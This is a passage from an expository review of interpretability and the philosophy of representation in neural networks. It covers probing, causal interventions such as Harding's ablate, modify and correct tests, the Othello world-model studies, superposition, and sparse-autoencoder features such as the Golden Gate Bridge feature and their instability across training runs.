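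The criterion that a probe can recover information from a state is easy to meet. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on move lists from the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. As a baseline, they also probed a copy with random weights. Linear probes on that copy misjudged 27 to 29 per cent of the tiles, whereas always guessing "empty" would misjudge 47 per cent. The random network therefore carried information about the board, even though 93.29 per cent of its top predictions were illegal moves. It did so because random weights preserve some of the information in the input, which a probe can then recover.

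Trained networks also carry information they don't need. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2021), removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until linear probes failed. They then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of deleting random directions. How well a probe could decode a property did not predict how much worse BERT became without it.

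In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy manipulated the training data instead. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still decode the property afterwards. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the models started with.

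Neuroscientists also have to distinguish information that can be decoded from brain activity from information the brain uses. In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (2018), Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson trained classifiers to tell the category of an object from brain scans of people looking at it. They also checked whether a classifier could predict how people categorised the objects. Category could be decoded throughout the visual system, but activity predicted behaviour in only some regions, most strongly towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex. Such predictions are weaker evidence of use than an intervention, because activity can predict behaviour without causing it.

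### Removing one property and leaving the rest

To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention she calls *ablate*. Unlike ordinary ablation, it removes only the information about one property from an activation.

The difficulty is that nobody knows how the decoder reads the property. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways it might do so. Plausible stand-ins are probes that succeed, are linear and are no larger than they need to be, though she would drop either of the last two requirements given evidence against it. An activation tells a probe less when the probe hesitates more between labels, which means that the entropy H of its prediction is higher. An edit a therefore has to satisfy

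H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

for every successful stand-in g. It also has to meet a control condition. For every other property Y, probes for Y should give almost the same predictions as before:

D(g_Y(h(s)) ‖ g_Y(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ.

The control condition guards against fat-handed edits, which change more than the property they target. In "The man with the children [blank] at us", BERT should assign a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". If an edit for grammatical number also disrupted BERT's analysis of which words belong together, BERT would do badly even if it still had the information about number.

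If the system uses the property, an *ablate* intervention should make its output worse in an expected way. For example, if the property is grammatical number, a model that gave "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent should move towards an even split. If it gave "was" 99 per cent instead, its output would be worse, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had stopped distinguishing singular from plural. Its predictions should hardly change for sentences where number doesn't affect the verb. If they do, the edit has probably disturbed another property.

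No experiment can train every possible probe or control for every other property. Harding treats her definitions as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. She recommends training several probes for each property, controlling for properties that appear in rival explanations, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. Hao and Linzen made this last kind of comparison when they edited BERT along random directions.

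### Repairing a mistake

A state that misrepresents something is different from a state that carries no information about it. The decoder takes the first to mean something, and what it takes it to mean is false. Harding's second intervention, *modify*, pushes the activation towards a label of the experimenter's choice. If q is the distribution that puts all its weight on this label, then every successful stand-in must satisfy

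D(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D(q ‖ g(h(s))),

and the control condition applies as before. Her third intervention, *correct*, is the special case in which q is the true label.

*Correct* should improve the system's performance on inputs that it gets wrong, whereas *ablate* should do harm on inputs that it handles well. In the "waltzes" example, researchers would push the activation towards "noun". If BERT had misrepresented the word at that point, its acceptability rating for the sentence should rise. If the rating doesn't rise, the mistake has some other source.

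Solinsky and Pakhomov came close to running such a test on Pythia when they removed the stray plural feature in sentences like "The lawyers that the minister …", which made the singular verb more likely. But whether they corrected a misrepresentation depends on what the feature means. It was false in these sentences if it means "the next verb has a plural subject", but true if it means "there was a plural noun earlier", in which case the mistake was in how later layers used it.

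The governor seems to pass all three tests too. If its arms stick at a low angle while the engine runs too fast, moving them to the correct angle slows it down. So anyone who agrees with van Gelder will want more than Harding's criteria, though others may accept that the arms represent speed in a minimal way.

### What makes an error an error

We need a standard for when a state is wrong. On Cummins's view, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity, which makes it hard to say that a part has failed at its function. *Teleosemantic* theories define function by history instead. On these theories, a state is supposed to indicate something because of how evolution or learning shaped the system, and it can fail to indicate it.

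The standard example is the frog, which snaps at small, dark things that fly past. This habit persisted because most such things were food. Philosophers disagree about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. Ruth Millikan's theory focuses on the consumer of the state, meaning whatever acts on it. The frog's consumer systems need food, so on her theory the state misrepresented the pellet. Karen Neander focuses on the producer. The job of the frog's visual system is to respond to small, dark, moving things, and the pellet is one, so on her theory the state was accurate even though the pellet wasn't food.

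Harding intends her criteria to suit both theories. In her setting, the encoder is the producer and the decoder is the consumer. This suggests that the two theories could judge Pythia's stray plural feature differently. It may be a good response to the word "lawyers", but it is a bad basis for predicting the next verb in the layers that use it.

She draws most directly on Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics (2018). On this theory, a component represents a property when it carries information about that property and this helps explain how the system performs a "task function". A task function is a robust behaviour that some process, such as natural selection or learning, has stabilised. For a network, the obvious such process is training. Each time a training text continued "The farmers near the clerk" with "know", training strengthened whatever in the network had made "know" more likely. This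 gave the network a standard of success that doesn't depend on what a later researcher finds interesting.

Iwan Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that the standard a model acquires depends on the kind of training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but few people had heard. A model that still completed "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would predict the text correctly but state a falsehood. Pretraining rewards only predicting text. When developers then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, the training penalises false answers partly because they are false, so truth can become part of the model's task. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reached a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

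Even for subject-verb agreement, whether a model has made an error depends on the standard used. People often write "the key to the cabinets are", so a pretrained model that gives "are" a fair chance there is predicting text well, although "are" is ungrammatical.

Harding avoids the problem by stipulating the task and its measure of success. Experiments can then proceed without a theory of how language models refer to the world. The drawback is that her notion of representation is relative to a task the researcher has picked.

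### Two other sets of criteria

Yetman proposes four conditions. A state R of a system represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism (in Craver's sense) behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed the map. It represents only the streets to someone who navigates by it, because nothing that person does has to do with ink.

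Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. Yetman does not include error in any of them, and deliberately ties representation to robust behaviour rather than to success. For example, someone who always reads a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map is still a representation.

A state can therefore meet Yetman's conditions, with a good probe and a successful intervention, while its content remains uncertain. Yetman discusses a study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a LLaMA model's activations to separate true from false statements. Accuracy ranged from 72.2 to 97.3 per cent, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, for some probes to below chance. The probes had apparently learned something that merely correlated with truth. Yetman replies that a state which tracks a correlate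 of truth still carries information about truth. That is correct, but it doesn't tell us whether the model represents truth or the correlate. An intervention could help if researchers took statements for which truth and the correlate differ, edited the activation to fit one or the other, and checked which edit improved the model's answers.

Williams starts from structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. In BERT, for instance, words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations. Such correspondences are cheap, because almost any structure mirrors something. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore adds two tests:

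1. *Causal sensitivity* requires later processing to respond to the relations in question. If the slight differences in colour between someone's neurons happened to mirror something, this would not matter, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.
2. *Success relevance* requires the system's success to depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one. The asteroids fail this test, because they make no difference to how well the frog does.

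Williams cites work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as partial evidence of causal sensitivity. They extracted a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added it in other contexts, it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Even if it had always worked, the model might have been relying on which words occur together in text, not on which cities are capitals.

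To separate these possibilities, Williams suggests changing the model's activations to match one structure or the other more closely. The two structures differ for Australia, which people mention with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. If matching the real capitals improves the model's performance more, the model uses that correspondence. Chen and colleagues (2023) tested only one structure. They pushed activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models got worse at identifying which country a city is in.

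| | Harding | Yetman | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the content | Information | Information | Structural correspondence |
| Evidence of use | Removing the information worsens the output | The state helps cause robust behaviour | Later processing responds to the structure, and a closer match brings more success |
| Standard of success | The researcher stipulates it | Not needed | Training history sets it |
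| Separate test for error | Yes | No | No |

### The board in a network trained on Othello

The Othello experiments are small, and old for AI research, but they let us work through all three of Harding's criteria. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which tile.

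Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random Othello games, written as lists of tiles such as E3 and F4. They did not give it the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. On ordinary test games, this network's error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

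In "Emergent World Representations", linear and small nonlinear probes classified each tile of an Othello board as black, white or empty from a network's activations. The nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent of tiles at the best layer, but the linear probes misclassified more than 20 per cent at every layer. The paper concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network and found that the problem was the labels. The network has to predict moves for both players in turn, so they trained linear probes to classify tiles as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of whoever moves next. These probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of tiles correctly, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes that used black and white. The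 information condition is therefore met, though for slightly different content from what people first looked for.

To test Use, Li and colleagues picked a tile and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe classified the disc on it as the other colour. They had to edit several successive layers, because the next layer partly undid an edit made at only one. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions scored against the same altered boards. For altered boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

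Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler edit. They added the probe's direction p for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation x,

x′ = x + αp,

where α sets the strength. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, against 2.73.

In Harding's terms these are *modify* interventions, which are more demanding than *ablate* interventions because the network had to switch to a particular new set of moves, not just assign lower probability to the old ones. The low error rates also go some way towards meeting the control condition, since the network should have got other moves wrong if the edits had scrambled other tiles.

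The third criterion has weaker support. Both teams changed a network's internal board, which is normally correct, to a false one. The network then moved as if the false board were real, so misrepresentation is possible in principle. This doesn't show that the network's own illegal moves come from misrepresenting the board. To find out, researchers could collect its illegal moves, check which tiles the probe reads wrongly, correct those tiles in the network's internal board, and see whether the moves become legal. The network with one error in 10,000 moves would provide few illegal moves to study. The network Li and colleagues trained on championship games would be a better subject because it predicted illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time.

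The network may also rely on the board more in some parts of the game than in others. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the network had all the legal moves right with the first layer at which their probes had the whole board right. From about move 30, the moves often came first. Most empty tiles are legal moves towards the end of a game, so the network might take a shortcut. But flipping discs in these later positions still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors against 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the task, or that it makes an early guess and refines it with the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its model of the board and then using it to predict legal moves, which is probably too simple for the second half of the game.

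Later studies have mostly strengthened the case for Information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the probing to a range of other language models and supports the original conclusion. However, showing that a network uses the information still requires edits like those above, because more probing cannot establish use.

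*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the Othello studies don't explain why a model of the board emerges, but none of Harding's criteria requires such an explanation. A teleosemantic account does need some link to training, and there is one here. Training rewarded legal moves, and, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, whether a move is legal depends on discs across the entire board.

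### Is representation only a way of modelling?

Some philosophers doubt that we need to show that anything is a representation. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* argues that describing parts of a system as representations helps scientists model its causal structure, and that we can understand how it helps without deciding what representation is. One of its examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that used gears to calculate astronomical relationships. Researchers who think of part of the device as representing the moon can use what they know about the moon's motion to work out what the gears do. Neuroscientists similarly use facts about faces or routes to form hypotheses about the brain.

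The paper denies that these explanations succeed *by* attributing a property called representation to the brain, but it doesn't deny that representation exists. Frances Egan's better-known deflationary view differs slightly. Egan does say what representation is, but holds that talk of it is only a gloss on scientific theories, which are not themselves about representation. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* calls this too dismissive, because ideas about representation help scientists at every stage of building a theory.

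This approach resolves the puzzle of the governor. An engineer can describe its arms as representing speed, but an equation for how the arms and the valve move together is a better model. With the Othello network, by contrast, thinking in terms of a board helped researchers work out which probes to train, which edits to make and which moves to expect afterwards. Someone who takes the deflationary view can accept all these results.

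Tyler Burge's general reply to such views is that scientists treat representation as a kind that figures in lawlike patterns, which is a reason to believe that the kind is real. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* responds that the success of neuroscience is reason to believe in the brain's parts and their causal structure, but not in a further property that the word "representation" names.

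The reply is more persuasive when it points to a specific pattern. Yetman borrows an example from Shea in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. The physical details differ every time, but one explanation covers all the cases: the squirrel represents where the feeder is. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that adding the same kind of direction had the predicted effect across 1,000 test positions. A realist can say that "it represents the tile" describes this regularity in the network, and that the regularity would exist whether or not anyone found it useful to model.

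Ramsey and Neander argue that deflationists like Egan face a dilemma. If the property deflationists call representation is very thin, their view amounts to denying that brains represent anything, and if it is substantial, their view is ordinary realism. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* avoids the dilemma by not defining the property at all.

This dispute makes little difference to most experiments, but it does affect how we classify errors. Under the paper's approach, modellers can decide whether a failure counts as a misrepresentation, according to what suits the model. Harding's *correct* intervention leaves less room for choice, because resetting a tile either makes an illegal move legal or doesn't. The dispute also affects what we may infer from a representation. The paper concedes that its approach doesn't work for every concept. For example, it may be useful to think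 of someone as guilty, but this alone would not justify punishing them. Similarly, someone who wants to argue from "part of this network represents the board" to "this network has beliefs about the board" needs the first claim to be more than a useful way of modelling the network.

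## Do single neurons and features represent concepts?

The edits to the Othello network's board representation changed its activations along directions that combine many neurons. Neuroscientists started with the simpler idea that one cell could represent one object.

### One cell for one object

In 1967, the neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain has "gnostic" cells, each of which responds to one familiar object, such as a particular face. Five years later, Horace Barlow summarised his view of perception in five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation*. One is that to understand the nervous system we have to look at how individual cells interact. Another is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. If only a few cells are active at a time, each must carry a lot of information, and it makes sense to ask what each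 one stands for.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues to show why stopping there is risky. Rigotti's team recorded from neurons in the prefrontal cortex during a task, then excluded those that were individually selective for some aspect of the task. They could still decode those aspects from the remaining neurons as a group, so the information doesn't depend on specialised cells. The decoding doesn't show whether the brain uses the information in the unselective neurons.

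In artificial networks, researchers can test directly whether selective units matter by removing them. Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), did this in image classifiers. They compared each unit's importance, measured by the damage from removing it, with its class selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to one class of image, such as dogs, than to the others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated.

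Ablating one unit at a time can understate a unit's importance if other units do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, mention a study that removed many units at once and found signs that selectivity helps. They instead penalised selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks don't need to learn class-selective units and sometimes do worse when they learn them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters during the first few passes through the training data.

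Class selectivity is also a narrow measure. A unit that detects edges at one angle could help to recognise many classes, so it would score low. Leavitt and Morcos cite another study in which removing strongly orientation-selective units did more harm than removing weakly selective ones. The class-selectivity results are therefore stronger evidence against a "dog neuron" than against neurons for simpler properties.

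Some interpretable units clearly affect a model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite 2020 work by David Bau and colleagues, who found units with a recognisable meaning and changed what the model did by manipulating them. Unit 776 in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM is a similar case. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test each time whether the neuron is the right thing to study, instead of assuming it is.

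The hypothesis seems to hold for a minority of neurons. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) searched TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, for neurons that track particular medical diagnoses. Fewer than one per cent of the neurons were both significantly informative about a diagnosis and significantly selective for it. One of these tracked diseases of the circulatory system. The measures rely on mutual information alone, so they show only that these neurons meet the first of Harding's criteria.

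### Why attention moved to directions

A layer with 512 neurons has only 512 perpendicular directions, so it could represent only 512 concepts if each one needed its own neuron or its own perpendicular direction. But a high-dimensional space has room for far more directions that are *almost* perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use these directions to represent more properties than they have dimensions.

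Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, state the usual version of the hypothesis as follows. An activation x is a sum of many directions v₁, v₂, …, each multiplied by a strength f that is usually zero:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

If each direction has length 1, a later layer can read off the strength of feature j by taking a dot product:

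vⱼ · x = fⱼ + (the sum of fᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all the other features i).

The second term is interference from the other features. Suppose no two directions have a dot product greater than 0.01 in absolute value, and twenty other features are active with the same strength as feature j. The interference is then at most 20 per cent of fⱼ. If thousands were active, it could exceed fⱼ. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

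If the hypothesis is right, there are more directions than neurons, and each neuron contributes to many directions. We should therefore expect most neurons to be hard to interpret, and some to respond to things as unrelated as lipstick and wild boars. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover these directions by reconstructing each activation from a few features. This aim is close to Barlow's dogma about complete representations with few active cells, but with directions in place of cells.

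*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared features with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. For 82 per cent of the features sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder was not just recovering single neurons. The features were also easier to interpret than the neurons, both when the researchers inspected them and when another model was used to describe them and predict their activity.

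A single direction can still be too small a unit to represent a concept. The days of the week form a cycle, but placing them along a line from Monday to Sunday would put those two adjacent days at opposite ends. On a circle, day k can sit at the angle 2πk/7, and adding two days means turning through two-sevenths of the circle. Engels and colleagues found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

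Any plane has two axes, so one might describe the circle as two ordinary features. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some choice of axes a and b makes it one of the following:

- **Separable.** The two coordinates are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- **A mixture.** The feature combines cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. An example is a set of directions for breeds of dog, only one of which is active at a time.

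A circle is neither. A point's position along one axis narrows down its position along the other, however the axes are rotated. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the rotation that minimized the mutual information between the two coordinates still left about 0.95 bits.

Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during tasks such as adding days to a weekday. They concluded that the circle is the basic unit of computation in these tasks. If so, a position in a plane represents "Tuesday", and no single direction has to represent it.

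### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known claim about a single direction concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, roughly 65 per cent of which never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. One of its active features responded to mentions of the bridge. The experiments are simple enough to check against each test in turn, though the work is old by the field's standards.

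*Specificity* means that when the feature is active, the text concerns the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the description "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted the text for about 1,000 activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). It rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the description. Some weaker activations were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

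*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are irrelevant to the bridge, so naming the feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That is a fair reason to study those activations, but it doesn't settle what the feature represents. The feature could track how close the input is to the Golden Gate Bridge in meaning, rather than whether it is about the bridge itself, and this would fit both the strong and the weak activations.

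*Sensitivity* is the reverse, whether the feature is active when the text is about the bridge. The evidence for this is weaker. Templeton and colleagues tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and in each language this feature had the highest average activation of any. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though they had trained the autoencoder only on text. But the first sentence of an encyclopedia article names its subject, so a harder test would use many descriptions of the bridge that never name it.

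These results show that the feature carries information about the bridge, which is Harding's first criterion. To show that the model uses this information, Templeton and colleagues steered it by fixing the feature at ten times its maximum recorded value while the model answered questions on other subjects. When asked about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take this to show that the model uses the feature to produce its output, and so that the feature is more than a correlate. They also point out that the steered model misapplies the idea of the bridge to itself, and that a concept has to allow for incorrect applications.

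The steering result does show that the direction has some connection to talk about the bridge. If the extreme value had merely broken the model, we would expect nonsense, or repeated talk of something unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also based their interpretation of the feature on texts that activate it, before they tested that interpretation where the feature was inactive.

But "exploits" refers to what the model normally does, and the experiment fails the matching condition. At that setting, the feature adds a vector to the residual stream ten times as long as any it added in the recordings. Transformers usually rescale the stream before each layer, so a vector that long shrinks the rest of the layer's input. Later layers might then produce bridge-related text through a mechanism that has little influence at ordinary values.

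Other features in the same study passed more informative tests. One was active on code that adds numbers. When Templeton and colleagues fixed it at five times its maximum while the model processed a function that *multiplies* 1 by 2, the model output 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum. This test is more informative because treating the code as addition would produce one particular wrong answer, whereas many different outputs would count as bringing up the bridge. However, the value was still too high for matching.

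Another feature was active on errors in code. Setting it to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model ignore a real error and give the output that correct code would have produced. The autoencoder never assigns a negative value to a feature, so the negative setting is entirely outside the natural range.

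Ablation, which sets a feature to zero, avoids much of the problem because sparse features are usually zero. Templeton and colleagues ablated features one at a time in a prompt where John wants to be alone and the model has to fill in how he feels. The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effect on how strongly the model favored "sad" over "happy". Some of the most active features, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be", had less effect. Zero may still be an unusual value for the ablated features in that particular sentence.

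For the bridge feature, the following experiments would come closer to meeting the conditions:

1. **Steering within the range.** Give the feature values between zero and its recorded maximum, at the kinds of word where it is normally active, and check whether the probability of bridge-related answers rises with the value.
2. **Ablation where the model succeeds.** Set the feature to zero while the model answers questions that describe the bridge without naming it. Answers about the bridge should get worse, and answers about Alcatraz should not.
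3. **An interchange.** Take a question about the city in which the Brooklyn Bridge stands, and give the Golden Gate feature and any Brooklyn Bridge feature the values they have in the matching question about the Golden Gate Bridge. The answer should change from New York to San Francisco.
4. **Correction of a real mistake.** Find questions in which the model confuses another bridge with the Golden Gate Bridge. If the feature is active there, turning it down should repair the answer.

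The fourth experiment would be a better test of misrepresentation than the model's claim to be a bridge, because the experimenters caused the model to make that false claim. In the second experiment, researchers should also ablate the autoencoder's many other features for places in and around San Francisco, since some of these may compensate.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Suppose the bridge feature passed all these tests. It would be tempting to conclude that the rest of the model works the same way. Lewis Smith, in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), warns against this step. Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and distinguishes two claims:

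- The *weak* claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions.
- The *strong* claim is that all or nearly all of them are.

Smith thinks the evidence supports the weak claim well. Researchers often combine the strong claim with the assumption of monosemanticity, which says that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. Together, the two assumptions imply that a long enough list of features would describe the model completely. Smith doubts that many researchers would defend this view outright, but argues that plans to list all of a model's features and check each one for safety depend on it.

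Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found. This has some support, because larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts, and the number of active features predicted how common a concept had to be before it was likely to have its own feature. If that relationship holds, an autoencoder would need about a billion active features to be likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

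Yet the missing boroughs may have no feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues suggest that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together pick out New York City. Smith goes further and borrows the idea of *tacit* representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player might have an explicit picture of the board in mind but no explicit statement of how knights move. That knowledge could lie in the way the player's mental processes work. If all knowledge had to be explicit, using each rule would require further rules, without end. Similarly, a group of circuits in a network could produce the right borough without any state that stands for it.

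Monosemanticity is hard to define because it is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a combination of breeds. Some features might also have no meaning outside the computation, like a loop counter in a program. Researchers who interpret features by looking at the texts that activate them would probably find such a feature baffling, even if its function was simple.

Smith's most concrete example comes from Pythia, the family of small models in which Solinsky and Pakhomov traced subject-verb agreement. Within one circuit, several features marked whether a noun was singular or plural, but the ordinary text that activated them most strongly suggested that they represented something more specific. Smith concludes, adapting Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, which may vary with context. This view fits the Pythia features that respond mostly to plural people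 or plural objects yet affect the verb in the same way. It also suggests that a label based on the examples that most strongly activate a feature is only a first guess at what the feature represents.

### Lists that change

Even where features represent something, different autoencoders produce different lists of features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their autoencoder with a million features, two in the one with four million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. The ones in the larger autoencoders were more specific versions of the first. Researchers call this feature splitting.

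In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the lists improve with size until they reach the right one. They call a set of units canonical if it is *unique*, *complete* (nothing is missing) and *atomic* (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they took features from a larger autoencoder and added them to a smaller one. The reconstruction should improve if a feature adds new information, but it gets worse if the smaller autoencoder already covers that information, because the information is then counted twice. They used eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Larger autoencoders had features of both kinds, so the smaller ones' lists of features were incomplete. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure" that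 the one with 768 lacked, and the smaller one made larger errors on texts where this feature was active.

To test whether features can be broken down into simpler ones, researchers trained a "meta-autoencoder" on the directions that another autoencoder had learned. It described each of 49,152 GPT-2 features as a combination of about four simpler features from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

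Such combinations appear because the autoencoder is trained to use few features at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, but each description needs two of them, such as "blue" and "square". With nine features, one for each combination, a single feature is enough. An autoencoder with room for nine will tend to learn the combinations, although the network may represent colour and shape separately. Smith notes that, in the extreme case, an autoencoder could learn a separate feature for every piece of text.

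Leask and colleagues' decompositions don't show that the simpler components are the real units either. The meta-autoencoder accounted for only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions, which leaves much of the typical feature unexplained. Like any sparse autoencoder, it is also trained to find combinations whether or not the network uses them.

Size isn't the only thing that changes the list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the random starting values. Each had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The estimated probability of reappearance is

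p = (number of other runs in which the feature reappears) / 95.

About 52 per cent of features were stable, with p of at least 0.95, and about 10 per cent were unstable, with p of at most 0.05. The average p was about 0.75. Unstable features still made up about 8 per cent after training was extended to ten billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues put reconstructions with some features removed back into GPT-2. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions considerably more than removing four times as many unstable features, a number chosen to make up for their lower activity. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features were also more often about superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

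Individual unstable directions rarely came back, but they occupied a similar region in each run, and the main dimensions of the unstable features in one run captured the unstable features in other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features, 20 of which they squeezed into a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, because many choices of directions within a plane reconstruct the data about equally well. The weekday circle may be a natural example, since Engels and colleagues expect an autoencoder to scatter many directions around such a plane.

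In GPT-2 the shared region was much larger than a plane. The effective dimension of the unstable features was 59 to 65 per cent of the whole space, compared with 80 to 81 per cent for the stable ones. Finding that the same subspace recurs is therefore much less specific than finding that a network represents days in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their artificial example doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

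Stability is useful evidence that a feature reflects the trained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, while automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. But stability also depends on the method. An older type of autoencoder had only 0.3 per cent unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately, so a method's consistency can come from insensitivity.

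Other researchers hope to avoid the problem by dividing up the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original. For any input, it should be possible to remove the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. They report less splitting than with methods based on activations, but concede that this presupposes that real networks have such "ground truth" mechanisms. Because weights stay the same from one sentence to the next, these pieces are better candidates for the machinery that produces and reads representations than for the vehicles themselves.

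### One correct list, or no features?

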